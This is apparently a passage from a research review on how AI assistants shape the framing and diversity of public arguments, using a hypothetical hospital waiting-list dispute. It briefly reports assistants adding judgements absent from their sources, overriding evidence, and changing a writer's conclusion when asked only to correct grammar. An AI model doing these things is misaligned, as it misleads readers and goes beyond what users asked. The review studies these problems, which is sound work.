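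Measured agreement also depends on how researchers choose and code the sample. *The As-If Machine* (2026) warns that selecting cases by the model's own label can inflate agreement, so it reports separate figures for 100 randomly drawn responses. The model's labels in that study also more closely matched those of the person who had turned the codebook into its prompt. High agreement with one coder may mean only that the prompt conveys that coder's reading of the codebook.

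The codebook can introduce the same bias. Kunjar and colleagues had a model write its own codebook, which matched five of their seven frames fairly well. But one model labelled the articles differently depending on which codebook it used, even for frames that sounded alike. Nakamura and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to help draft their codebooks and as one of the coders. They checked the drafts against the original studies and got similar results with three more detailed codebooks from published research, which makes serious bias less likely. For the waiting-list case, people should write the list of frames, drawing on human texts as well as assistants' answers. Otherwise, the list might omit frames that only the public uses.

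Using several model families protects against the quirks of any one family. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), six models, two from each of three companies, applied a fixed codebook to conversations. A code counted if at least three models assigned it, so no company's models could decide the result alone. Each model had to support every code with an exact quotation so that a person could check what it was based on.

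But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models frequently gave the same wrong answer on standard tests, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99% of the questions that both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though on only 46 exam questions. These tests had right answers, which frames often lack, but models probably share biases when judging frames too. If most assistants favour efficiency arguments, a vote among them could confirm that bias.

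Blind coding means coders don't know whether a text came from a person or an assistant, or when it was written. Blinding can also help settle disputes between coders. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes a test in which an independent expert judges human and model codes without knowing which is which, so that the human code doesn't win automatically. Hiding the source of a text is harder, because many readers recognise an assistant's style. Researchers could have a model rewrite everything in one plain style, but the rewriting might change the frames.

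AI assistants may influence human coders too. Someone who consults one every day may find efficiency arguments natural and notice them more readily than a coder would have in 2021. Researchers could check for this by asking today's coders to label articles from the Media Frames Corpus without seeing the existing labels, which people assigned years before ChatGPT. A consistent difference between the old and new labels could mean that coders now recognise frames by a different standard, though differences in training could also explain it.

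## Do public arguments become less varied after people adopt assistants?

If thousands of people ask the same few models about the waiting list and get similar answers, the letters in the newspaper could make fewer distinct arguments, even if none of those arguments is new. Several experiments have found that people write more similar texts when a model helps them. But this evidence is mostly about generated text. There is much less evidence on whether people's own arguments become less varied, and apparently none from a new controversy.

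### Style, content and arguments

Letters are diverse in style if their wording and structure differ, in content if they bring up different subjects and examples, and in argument if they give different reasons. One kind of diversity can fall while another stays the same. A model that polishes 100 letters may make them sound alike without changing anyone's reasons. Letters can also differ in style but not in argument, as when 100 people each say in their own words that money shouldn't decide who has surgery first.

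The answer also depends on whether researchers measure variety within each person's text or across people. Suppose letter writers used to make one argument each, all different, and an assistant now gives all of them the same three. Each letter now contains more arguments, but every letter makes the same ones.

Researchers often measure variety across people with average pairwise similarity. They use an embedding model to score how close every pair of texts is, then average the scores. The usual score, cosine similarity, runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the texts are more alike.

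This method doesn't require a list of arguments, but the score can change with style alone. *emb-diversity* (2026) compares about 800 essays by people with about as many by models on the same topics. With an embedding model designed to capture meaning, the average distance between two essays was almost the same for people (0.825) and models (0.824). With one designed to capture style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Many embedding models respond to both meaning and style, so if people start having a model polish their letters, similarity may rise even if their arguments stay the same. Similarity could also fall without any change in the arguments if people switch from one popular assistant to several with different styles.

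### The effective number of arguments

Once coders have identified the main argument in each letter, researchers can measure diversity without comparing the wording. Entropy, H, depends on the share p of letters that make each argument:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Entropy (H) is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often convert it into the effective number of arguments, e^H. This is the number of equally common arguments that would have the same entropy as the observed mix.

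| Argument about the sales | Even mix | One argument dominates | Dominance weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need should decide who has surgery first | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Patients may give up what is theirs | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Trading gets more benefit from the same operations | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Poor patients will feel pressed to sell | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| The hospital will have less reason to shorten the queue | 20% | 5% | 10% |
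| Effective number of arguments | 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

A plain count would give five arguments in every column. When one argument dominates, the effective number is about three, meaning the debate is only about as diverse as one with three equally common arguments. The effective number doesn't depend on which argument dominates. It would stay the same if the majority of letter writers, who argued from need, switched to liberty and those who argued from liberty switched to need.

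The collections must also be the same size, because small ones miss rare arguments. With the shares in the column where one argument dominates, 100 letters would almost always include all five arguments. Ten letters would include only 3.3 on average, and their effective number would typically be about 2.6. If the newspaper printed 100 letters in the first week and ten in the fourth, the debate would seem to have narrowed even if each argument's share had stayed the same.

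Researchers can avoid this by comparing random samples of equal size. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, do this with a formula for how often an argument is unique. Suppose a group has n arguments, and one of them overlaps with d of the others. In a random sample of m arguments that includes it, the chance that none of the rest overlaps with it is:

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

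Suppose nine people, including you, write essays, and one of the others makes the same argument as you. In a random sample of five essays that includes yours, the chance that your argument is unique is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or 50%, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The group's unique rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments.

### Experiments on writing with a model

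For an early experiment reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics. The writers wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with suggestions from GPT-3, and 100 with suggestions from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it helped with.

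The researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the wording of these lists overlapped. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays that people wrote alone and 0.166 for essays written with InstructGPT. With GPT-3 it was 0.158, not significantly different from writing alone. At one of several thresholds for counting two points as the same, 94% of key points were unique in the solo essays and 88% in the InstructGPT essays. These differences are small, and shared wording is only a rough guide to shared argument.

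The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' words from the model's. The text that people typed was as diverse with a model as without one. The loss of diversity came mainly from the text InstructGPT generated, so the experiment is evidence of the effect of generated text rather than of people adopting the model's language in their own writing. The contrast with GPT-3 suggests that training on human preferences makes a model's suggestions more uniform, though the two models may have differed in other ways.

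People's writing may converge more when a model gives them ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one short idea from GPT-4, others up to five, and the rest got no help. Readers rated stories by people with access to AI ideas as more novel, but those stories were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with access to one idea and 0.72 with access to up to five. The unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

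*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), a preregistered study of metaphors, also found that variety fell mainly when AI supplied the ideas. Differences among the writers still carried over into their metaphors when they came up with the ideas themselves and used AI only for other parts of the work.

How people use a model seems to matter for arguments too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. The 27 who relied on it heavily wrote essays that clustered together, and the share of these essays that took no side was 69% higher than in the group without a model. The other 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the group without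 one. But participants chose how much to use the model, and people with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would avoid this problem.

*Who Thinks First?*, an experiment from October 2026, found no narrowing. The average spread of essays in meaning was 0.188 among people who used a standard chatbot and 0.179 among people who wrote without AI. Essays by AI alone had a spread of only 0.065, so the measure could detect uniform text. The chatbot may still have influenced people. On the main dimension of meaning, the standard chatbot users' essays were further from the unaided essays than were those of two groups who could not use their chatbot at first. Essays can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, and a study that measured only spread would miss this.

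These results may differ partly because the studies used different tasks. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that existing studies cover only a few set-ups, tasks and groups of users.

### Models often make the same argument

Kim and colleagues measured arguments more directly, although they studied what models write, not what people adopt. They collected 1,039 essays people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates, then had five models from different companies answer the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% of the overlap judgements.

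Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models said that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. The models also gave similar reasons. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

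The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably overstates the difference between assistants and the public. Each model wrote several essays per debate, but the comparison used one representative argument from each model, which removes any variety in a model's own answers. Editors invited the human writers, presumably in part because they expected disagreement, and ordinary letter writers would repeat one another more.

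Kim and colleagues also left out debates that depend on fast-changing events, so their main results do not cover controversies newer than the models' training data. They ran a smaller test on six recent *Boston Review* forums, some of which were published after the training cutoffs of three of the models. In that test, 84.0% of human arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models', so memorisation of the debates doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

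Models may also leave out certain kinds of argument. *DOCKET* (2026) compares comments on proposed US regulations written by people and by models. Procedural claims made up 60% of the models' claims and 16% of people's, while claims from experience made up 0.8% of the models' and 5.8% of people's. In the waiting-list case, a model with the same tendency might discuss the hospital's consultation process and omit what it is like to wait a year for a new hip. If many people had models write their letters, such accounts could become rarer even though patients had as much to tell as before.

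### Research papers, local news and petitions

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured the style of 80,238 computer science papers from arXiv, 379,583 articles from the local news service Patch, and 318,490 stories from Reddit. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated the variance of the scores for each month from January 2018. A low variance means most texts are about equally complex.

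After ChatGPT's release, the variance declined in all three collections. It dropped immediately in local news and more gradually on Reddit. On arXiv it had already been falling, but the decline became almost three times as steep.

Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the monthly share of AI-written text helped predict later variance. It did for arXiv and Reddit but not for local news. This is weak evidence that AI caused the decline. The Reddit test used values from up to 20 earlier months in a series of only 83, which leaves little data for the test. The shares were estimated with Binoculars, the detector that Geng and Trotta found could hardly recognise model-edited arXiv abstracts.

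A separate experiment makes the connection with AI more plausible. When Sourati and colleagues had models polish older texts, the variance in complexity fell by 21–50%, depending on the model and the kind of text. They concluded that the core content survived, because 87% of the polished texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 to their originals. But such scores can be high even for texts with different content. Doshi and Hauser, who also used OpenAI embeddings, found an average similarity of 0.83 between stories written without AI help and AI ideas the writers had never seen.

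Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays that students wrote in 2021 about self-driving cars. The models' revisions moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions varied in direction. Sometimes a model changed the writer's conclusion when asked to correct only the grammar.

Not all published writing shows a loss of variety. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) finds that the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles were as varied in vocabulary and grammar in 2025 as in 2023. However, ChatGPT was released before 2023, so the comparison has no baseline from before its release, and professional editors may keep the newspaper's style stable.

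The best evidence that an AI tool made public writing more alike comes from the petition website Change.org. In October 2023, the site gave all users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Users in Australia got it eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used this delay as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Relative to the trend in Australia, the average similarity between pairs of petitions in the other three countries rose by 0.056, which is 23% of its earlier level of 0.240.

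Part of this increase may come from a change in style. The typical petition became about 50% longer, and verbs such as "implement" and "establish" became more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been the most frequent. Corpus and colleagues also estimate that the tool generated over half of the petitions by people who had access to it, so the increase is weak evidence of how those people would argue without it. Each week's petitions also concern many different causes, so they could become more similar without people making fewer arguments about any one cause.

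### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that a feedback loop could make people's beliefs less varied. Models learn beliefs from human data and repeat them to users, who mistake the repetition for independent support and become more confident in them. Developers then train new models on data from these users. Lock-in occurs when one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays that way.

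They first describe the loop mathematically, with one model and N − 1 users who all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. The model gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the model's belief a weight of λ₂. Each time confidence passes from the users to the model and back, the loop multiplies it by:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows faster than new evidence can correct it, and the group settles on a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1. But the users in this model never talk to one another or notice that they are hearing their own beliefs again, so the model shows only how lock-in could happen.

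To look for the effect in practice, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models on one website over a year. They removed about 98,000 conversations that looked automated and used a language model to extract concepts from the rest. They then arranged the concepts in a tree, with broad themes dividing into narrower ones, and focused on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

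Their main measure takes random pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch of the tree that contains both:

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / b) / log(T)

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and b is the number in the branch. If the tree has a million concepts and every pair meets in a branch of 1,000, diversity is 0.5. Diversity is 1 if every pair meets only at the top of the tree, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

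Over the year, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5, so there was no general decline. The evidence for a decline was stronger around model updates. The trend in diversity turned downwards on all three dates when the website switched to a new version and there were enough data. An alternative measure, the entropy of topics, turned upwards on one of those dates, though not significantly (p = 0.06). Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for differences between them. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were significant, and the decline on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

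A gradual change in who used the website would not explain a sudden change in diversity on the date of an update. But a new model version differs from the old one in more than its training data, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped and call the evidence early-stage.

The analysis also measures the concepts people bring up with an assistant rather than the arguments they make. Two people who ask about abortion raise the same concept even if they hold opposite views. The variety of concepts could therefore decline even if the variety of arguments did not.

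### Assistants may introduce new arguments

Assistants could make public debate more varied by introducing people to arguments they would not otherwise have encountered. Someone who reads only the local newspaper may know one or two arguments about the waiting list. When Kim and colleagues asked models for a varied set of essays, a typical model covered about half of the distinct main arguments that human writers had made, and the five models together covered 74%. That is probably more than most readers could list. Depending on the model, 40% to 52% of its arguments matched nothing the human writers had said.

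Much depends on how people ask assistants for arguments. People who ask for a single answer are likely to get the same common argument, while those who ask for a range will see more. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that using several assistants with different roles might also show writers more possibilities than using one.

In an experiment with more than 800 people, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw many AI ideas produced ideas that differed more from one another. Participants in the study, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, saw examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT, or both, then thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre. Variety also grew faster in the groups that saw many AI examples. Seeing only a few had no such effect.

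One possible reason is that people in the comparison groups saw only one another's ideas and may have copied them, while ChatGPT brought in ideas from outside. Whether an assistant narrows or widens a debate may also depend on what people would otherwise have read. But thinking of uses for a tyre is very different from arguing about politics, and nobody seems to have run this experiment on a public controversy.

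Uptake can therefore raise diversity as well as lower it. Suppose 60% of letters argue from need, and assistants persuade some of these writers to argue from efficiency or the pressure on poor patients instead. If the shares move from the table's "one argument dominates" column to its "dominance weakens" column, the effective number rises from 3.2 to 4.4. A researcher who looked only for narrowing would conclude that assistants had no influence.

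### How much would the debate have narrowed anyway?

Arguments in a public debate normally become less varied over time. In the first days after the newspaper's report, people are likely to try out many arguments about the sales. Later, they repeat the ones that drew a response, reporters return to familiar angles, and organisations settle on official positions. The letters would probably become less varied even if nobody used an assistant, so a decline after people adopt assistants is weak evidence by itself that assistants caused it.

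A before-and-after comparison of the arXiv series would have attributed the whole decline after ChatGPT's release to AI, even though more than a third of it continued an earlier trend. Sourati and colleagues could allow for that trend because they had almost five years of earlier data. A new controversy has no earlier data, so researchers have to compare it with other disputes.

Researchers could compare the debate with similar controversies from before 2022, such as disputes over organ sales or private treatment in public hospitals. They would calculate the effective number of arguments for each week, using equal sample sizes and equally detailed lists of arguments. Suppose the figure for the waiting-list letters falls from 3.2 to 2.4 in four weeks, a drop of 25%. That is unremarkable if the older disputes narrowed by 20% on average, and some by 35%. If none narrowed by more than 10%, the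 new debate has narrowed unusually fast. Assistants could be a cause, but so could changes in news coverage or social media since the older disputes.

Comparing people with low and high exposure to assistants within the same controversy would help separate these causes. If both groups start at 3.2, and the low-exposure group falls to 2.7 while the high-exposure group falls to 2.2, assistants might explain the extra fall of 0.5. The groups would have to be similar in other ways, because heavy users of assistants may also read the same websites and take their arguments from there. As with words, second-hand uptake could hide part of the effect.

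No study seems to combine these comparisons. A study based only on letters would also have to rule out the possibility that assistants wrote the text, for example by asking some of the letter writers to give their arguments in conversation, without an assistant.

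## Where does an assistant get its framing of an issue newer than its training data?

An assistant that gives thousands of readers the same argument about the waiting list may have found that argument in the local newspaper. A study that credited the assistant with the newspaper's framing would then be wrong about its origin. Because the story broke after the training cutoff, the assistant's framing must come from pages it retrieves, older disputes it learned about in training, habits it acquired in later training, or its instructions and the user's question.

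### From a question to an answer

People often ask models about events that happened more than a year after their training cutoff. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on each day's news for two weeks in February 2026. One of them, GPT-5, had a cutoff of September 2024.

Suppose a reader asks whether a hospital should let patients sell their places in the queue. The assistant's software combines the question with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that users normally don't see. The model either answers directly or writes search queries. If it searches, the software adds text from some of the resulting pages to the model's input. The model draws on all of this and its training to write the answer, so a reader can't tell from the wording alone whether a phrase came from a news report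 or from training.

Retrieval supplies many of the facts. Suzgun and colleagues asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports. When they turned off web search for the questions on US and Canadian news, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing among the five options would have scored 20%, so the models could often infer the answer from what they already knew about the people and issues involved. A model can also use what it already knows to frame a new event. Even if it finds nothing about the hospital, it can compare the sales with older disputes over organ markets or private surgery.

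Relying on old knowledge can also make an answer out of date. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the answers were usually right. But on 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. The model had probably relied on its training data or an old web page.

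Later training can add habits that apply to any topic, such as listing two sides, hedging, or describing disputes in terms of "autonomy" and "equity". The evidence for these habits comes mostly from older issues. It includes the neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment and the shared arguments that Kim and colleagues found.

System prompts can encourage similar habits. Suzgun and colleagues quote Grok's published prompt, which includes the instruction to "search for a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". Claude's has an instruction to acknowledge when it isn't certain. The researchers don't claim that these instructions explain the differences they found, because the products also differ in training and search tools. OpenAI and Google do not publish the prompts for the products in the study.

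The user's question can also supply the frame. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events, for example by attributing a figure to the wrong organisation. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the false premise 20% of the time, and GPT-5 64%. The test covered only facts, with 100 English questions per model, but loaded questions might have a similar effect. If someone asks why the hospital is letting the rich jump the line, the assistant may search for those words, find the hospital's critics, and return an answer about fairness, the frame the user started with.

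### The parts of one answer

Suppose the assistant answers that, according to the hospital, the scheme makes nobody else wait longer, but that one patient called it unfair. It adds that poor patients might feel pressured to sell, as in a market for kidneys, and concludes that "queue trading" requires a balance between autonomy and equity. Different parts of this answer could have different origins.

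| Part of the answer | Probable origin | What could be AI-originated |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's defence and the patient's complaint | Retrieved news report and statement | The selection of these sources and remarks over others |
| The comparison with a market for kidneys | Older disputes in the training data | The choice of analogy, if no retrieved page makes it |
| The balance between autonomy and equity | Habits from later training, or company instructions | The order and weight of the considerations, and the moral vocabulary |
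| The term "queue trading" | The model's own wording, or a retrieved page | The label, if nobody had used it for the sales before |

The analogy may matter most, because it can frame the whole issue. A comparison with kidney sales suggests that the problem is pressure on the poor and the remedy is a ban. The assistant could instead have compared the sales to an airline paying passengers to give up their seats, which would make them look like a voluntary deal that benefits both sides. Both comparisons fit the facts about the hospital, so an accuracy check would miss the difference.

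New labels are the easiest part of a framing to trace, since researchers can search for the first use of a phrase. It is much harder to tell where an assistant got the weight it gives each consideration, because the news coverage may already mention all of them.

### Which sources assistants cite

Assistants choose their sources from what publishers let them read. In the tests by Suzgun and colleagues, every question came from a BBC article, yet Grok 4 cited the BBC only 28.5% of the time, GPT-5 0.2% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never. The researchers think this reflects the BBC's restrictions on automated access, and each company's compliance with them, at least as much as the quality of their search tools. Claude still answered 90% of the questions correctly, presumably because other sites had reported the same facts.

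Such a restriction could change how an assistant frames the waiting-list story. If the local newspaper blocks AI companies but the hospital's website does not, the assistant might find only the hospital's statement and present the sales as a gain in efficiency. The framing would come from the hospital, but more readers would see it because of how the assistant gathers its sources.

Language also affects which sources chatbots use. Suzgun and colleagues found that the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet when answering questions in Hindi. In one case, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but the models answered with the 10–12% given in English sources. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely.

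Across a wider range of questions, Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found that only about 9% of over 366,000 citations in answers from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models were to news sources. Those citations went mostly to a small number of left-leaning outlets, and few went to outlets with low credibility. Yang did not code frames, however, and an outlet's political leaning is only a rough guide to how it would frame a hospital's waiting list.

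The sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, can be compared with the ordinary results on the same page. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026, according to the university's news site (WashU, 2026). Of the domains the overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. Someone who reads only the summary may therefore get an account based partly on sites they would not otherwise have seen, though those sites may still frame the story the same way as the ordinary results.

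### How faithfully they render their sources

One of the largest international studies of how assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was poor sourcing (31% of answers), such as a link to a page that did not support the claim, followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

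The rating that comes closest to measuring framing is "editorialization", which means adding a judgement that the cited source does not contain. The journalists found significant cases in 141 (6%) of the 2,221 answers that referred to their own organisation's content. The rate for Gemini was 11%. ChatGPT, for example, described President Trump's method of setting tariffs as "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word.

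The 6% is a poor estimate of how often an answer's framing is AI-originated. It could be too low because the rating covers added words, and an answer could repeat a source's sentences faithfully but lead with the side that the source put last. Some of the answers rated as lacking context had this kind of problem. For example, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and mentioned only one of them. The estimate could also be too high, since an assistant may have taken an "added" judgement from a page it read but didn't cite. ChatGPT could have found "flawed" in many articles about the tariffs.

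In other cases, the assistants repeated a source's framing. Copilot called the 2026 football World Cup a "historic event" after relying only on pages from FIFA, the tournament's organiser. It also presented the White House's explanation of the tariffs as fact, although several economists had disputed it. If an assistant repeated the hospital's defence of the sales in the same way, readers might take the efficiency frame for the assistant's own view.

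The study's design affects how far these results apply to ordinary use. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's content where possible, and the broadcasters removed their technical blocks for the test. The answers date from May and June 2025, and companies have since replaced the models that produced them. A Polish replication presented in January 2026 had similar results, as Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*. In the WashU audit, about 11% of 98,020 claims in Google's overviews either lacked support in the cited pages or contradicted them.

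Suzgun and colleagues examined the causes of 1,497 wrong answers. Of these, 71.5% occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a different source with different details. In another 8.2%, the model had the evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. Those 123 answers were about 1% of the 12,600 in the study. These shares are approximate, because three language models classified the errors by vote and were unanimous on only 54.5% of them. The errors also concern facts such as dates and figures, where a source leaves little room for interpretation. A model probably has more influence over which considerations an answer emphasises than over such facts.

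### Do assistants from different companies agree?

Assistants often rely on different sources for the same story. Suzgun and colleagues found that each chatbot had its own citation pattern. Yang found that models from different companies cited different news outlets but shared habits, such as relying on a small number of outlets. There seems to be no study of whether assistants also frame breaking news differently.

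In the EBU and BBC report, the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT whether Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT named Canada and Mexico as the main targets. Perplexity, answering the Belgian broadcaster VRT, named the European Union. The contrast is suggestive, but the two questions were in different languages, went to different assistants and requested different broadcasters' content, any of which could explain it.

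Agreement between assistants would be ambiguous too. If assistants that had read different pages all compared the sales to a market for kidneys, the comparison could plausibly come from their similar training, or from one newspaper report that all the pages were based on. A shared source is likely for a local story, which may have only one original report.

### When a frame counts as AI-originated

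A frame is AI-originated to the extent that assistants add it to what their sources contain, or give it more weight than readers would have found without assistants. The user's question must not have supplied it either. The assistant need not have invented the frame. People have argued about kidney sales for decades, but if nobody had connected kidney sales with the hospital, an assistant that did so would have brought a new frame into this debate.

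Researchers can apply this criterion by coding three sets of texts for their main frame. Suppose efficiency is the main frame in 20% of the coverage that readers would otherwise have seen, 35% of the pages that assistants retrieve, and 50% of their answers. The total difference of 30 percentage points then has two parts:

answers − coverage = (retrieved pages − coverage) + (answers − retrieved pages)

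In this example, the selection of pages accounts for 15 points of the difference and the writing of the answers for the other 15. If efficiency were also the main frame in 50% of the retrieved pages, the whole difference would come from selection. If it were the main frame in 50% of all three sets, the assistants would only be reproducing the balance of the coverage. The more an answer relies on retrieved reporting, the less of its framing is the assistant's own, although the assistant may still have chosen which reporting to use.

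The baseline for coverage should reflect what people would otherwise have read. A count of every page about the hospital would give an obscure blog as much weight as the newspaper's front page. Ordinary search results are a reasonable baseline for people who would have used a search engine, but not for those who would have read the newspaper.

Assistants don't always cite what they have read, so researchers' record of the retrieved pages may be incomplete. Researchers can avoid this problem by turning off web search and giving a model the pages directly. They could ask about the sales many times, half the time with the newspaper's full report and half the time with a version that leaves out the patient's complaint. If fairness is equally prominent in both sets of answers, the complaint did not cause that emphasis. The rest of the report might still suggest unfairness, so a third version could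 describe the sales as plainly as possible. Even a plain description has to name the practice, and "selling a place" may lead to different answers than "swapping places for a fee".

Researchers who don't control the pages an assistant retrieves cannot tell from its outputs alone which part of the system produced a frame. Camargo (2026) proves a version of this in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. Suppose a model would continue a sentence with "unfair" half the time and "efficient" half the time. A company could add software that multiplies the first probability by 0.4 and the second by 1.6, so users see "unfair" 20% of the time and "efficient" 80%. Another model might produce the same percentages because of its training, and researchers could not tell the two systems apart however many answers they collected. The proof shows that such steering is possible, not that any company does it. Camargo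 argues that hidden instructions and retrieval can create the same ambiguity.

For the study of uptake, whether the assistant retrieved a frame matters more than whether the frame came from training, instructions or steering. A retrieved frame may be someone else's, while frames from the other three sources count as the assistant's own. Those three sources do differ in how long a frame is likely to last, since a company can change a system prompt overnight.

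The balance between these origins probably changes as a story develops. In the first days, an assistant may find only the newspaper's report and the hospital's statement. With so little to select from, it can add its own framing mainly through analogies, emphasis and labels. Later, it can draw on columns and letters, but AI may have helped to write some of those. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of American newspapers that found about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated. If a columnist took the kidney comparison from one assistant and another assistant then retrieved the column, the comparison would look like human framing.

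## How can one know what assistants said about an issue, and when?

Researchers who want to test whether the public took a frame from assistants need to know how assistants framed the issue on each date. They can't look up old answers as they can old newspapers, because the answers are in users' private accounts. Asking the same question again doesn't recover them, because the assistant will find newer web pages and the company may have changed or withdrawn the model.

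*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares two versions of Grok in conversations about abortion. The older version, Grok 3, took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the first question, and seldom did so when users pressed it once. When they pressed again, it took a position mainly with liberals, including 68% of moderately liberal users. The comparison was possible only because the author had saved the Grok 3 conversations in February 2026. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can collect more.

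An assistant's answers to the same prompt vary from run to run, so a single saved answer can show that it once produced a framing, but not how often it did so. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) describes a 2024 audit in which Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots prompts based on disinformation about the war in Ukraine. For up to 53% of the prompts, repeating the same prompt in a new chat changed how accurate the answer was.

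A better record is an archived audit, a dated, stored series of assistants' answers to fixed questions, repeated over time.

### Ask Me Twice

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, keeps dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. Its project Ask Me Twice is meant to do the same for chatbots' answers. The project sends questions to many chatbots around the world on a schedule and stores the prompts and answers, including some conversations with several turns, in the Wayback Machine (Graham 2026, *Ask Me Twice*). Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, says the project is meant to make these records available to researchers, journalists and policymakers.

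In November 2025, CNN reported that the Archive's staff were writing hundreds of questions a day based on the news, according to a reprint by the local broadcaster KRDO. The Archive also saves the AI summaries above Google's search results. The daily questions could capture what assistants said in the first days of a national controversy, when a record is most valuable. They might miss a local dispute like the one over the waiting list, and a question written for one day's news would have to be asked again later to show whether the answers had changed.

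In July 2026, Graham still called the project a work in progress and was looking for people to help. His description doesn't list the chatbots or give the number of stored answers or the terms of access. For now, researchers who study a particular issue would be wise to run their own audit as well.

### Twelve models in an election season

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, queried 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November 2024. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, over 12,000 in total. Some versions added an instruction, such as "Explain your reasoning", and others added a detail about the user, such as "I am a Democrat".

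Some of the questions, such as how Americans had debated an issue before 2024, should have had the same answer all season. The answers to others, such as which candidate voters trusted on that issue, could change during the campaign. Eight of the models had no web access, so changes in their answers could not have come from reading the news.

To find changes among so many answers, Cen and colleagues turned each one into an embedding and measured its distance from the model's average answer to the same question. They found gradual drift as well as sudden steps on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October step appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with the model's update from its May version to its August version. The researchers found no clear cause for the other two steps.

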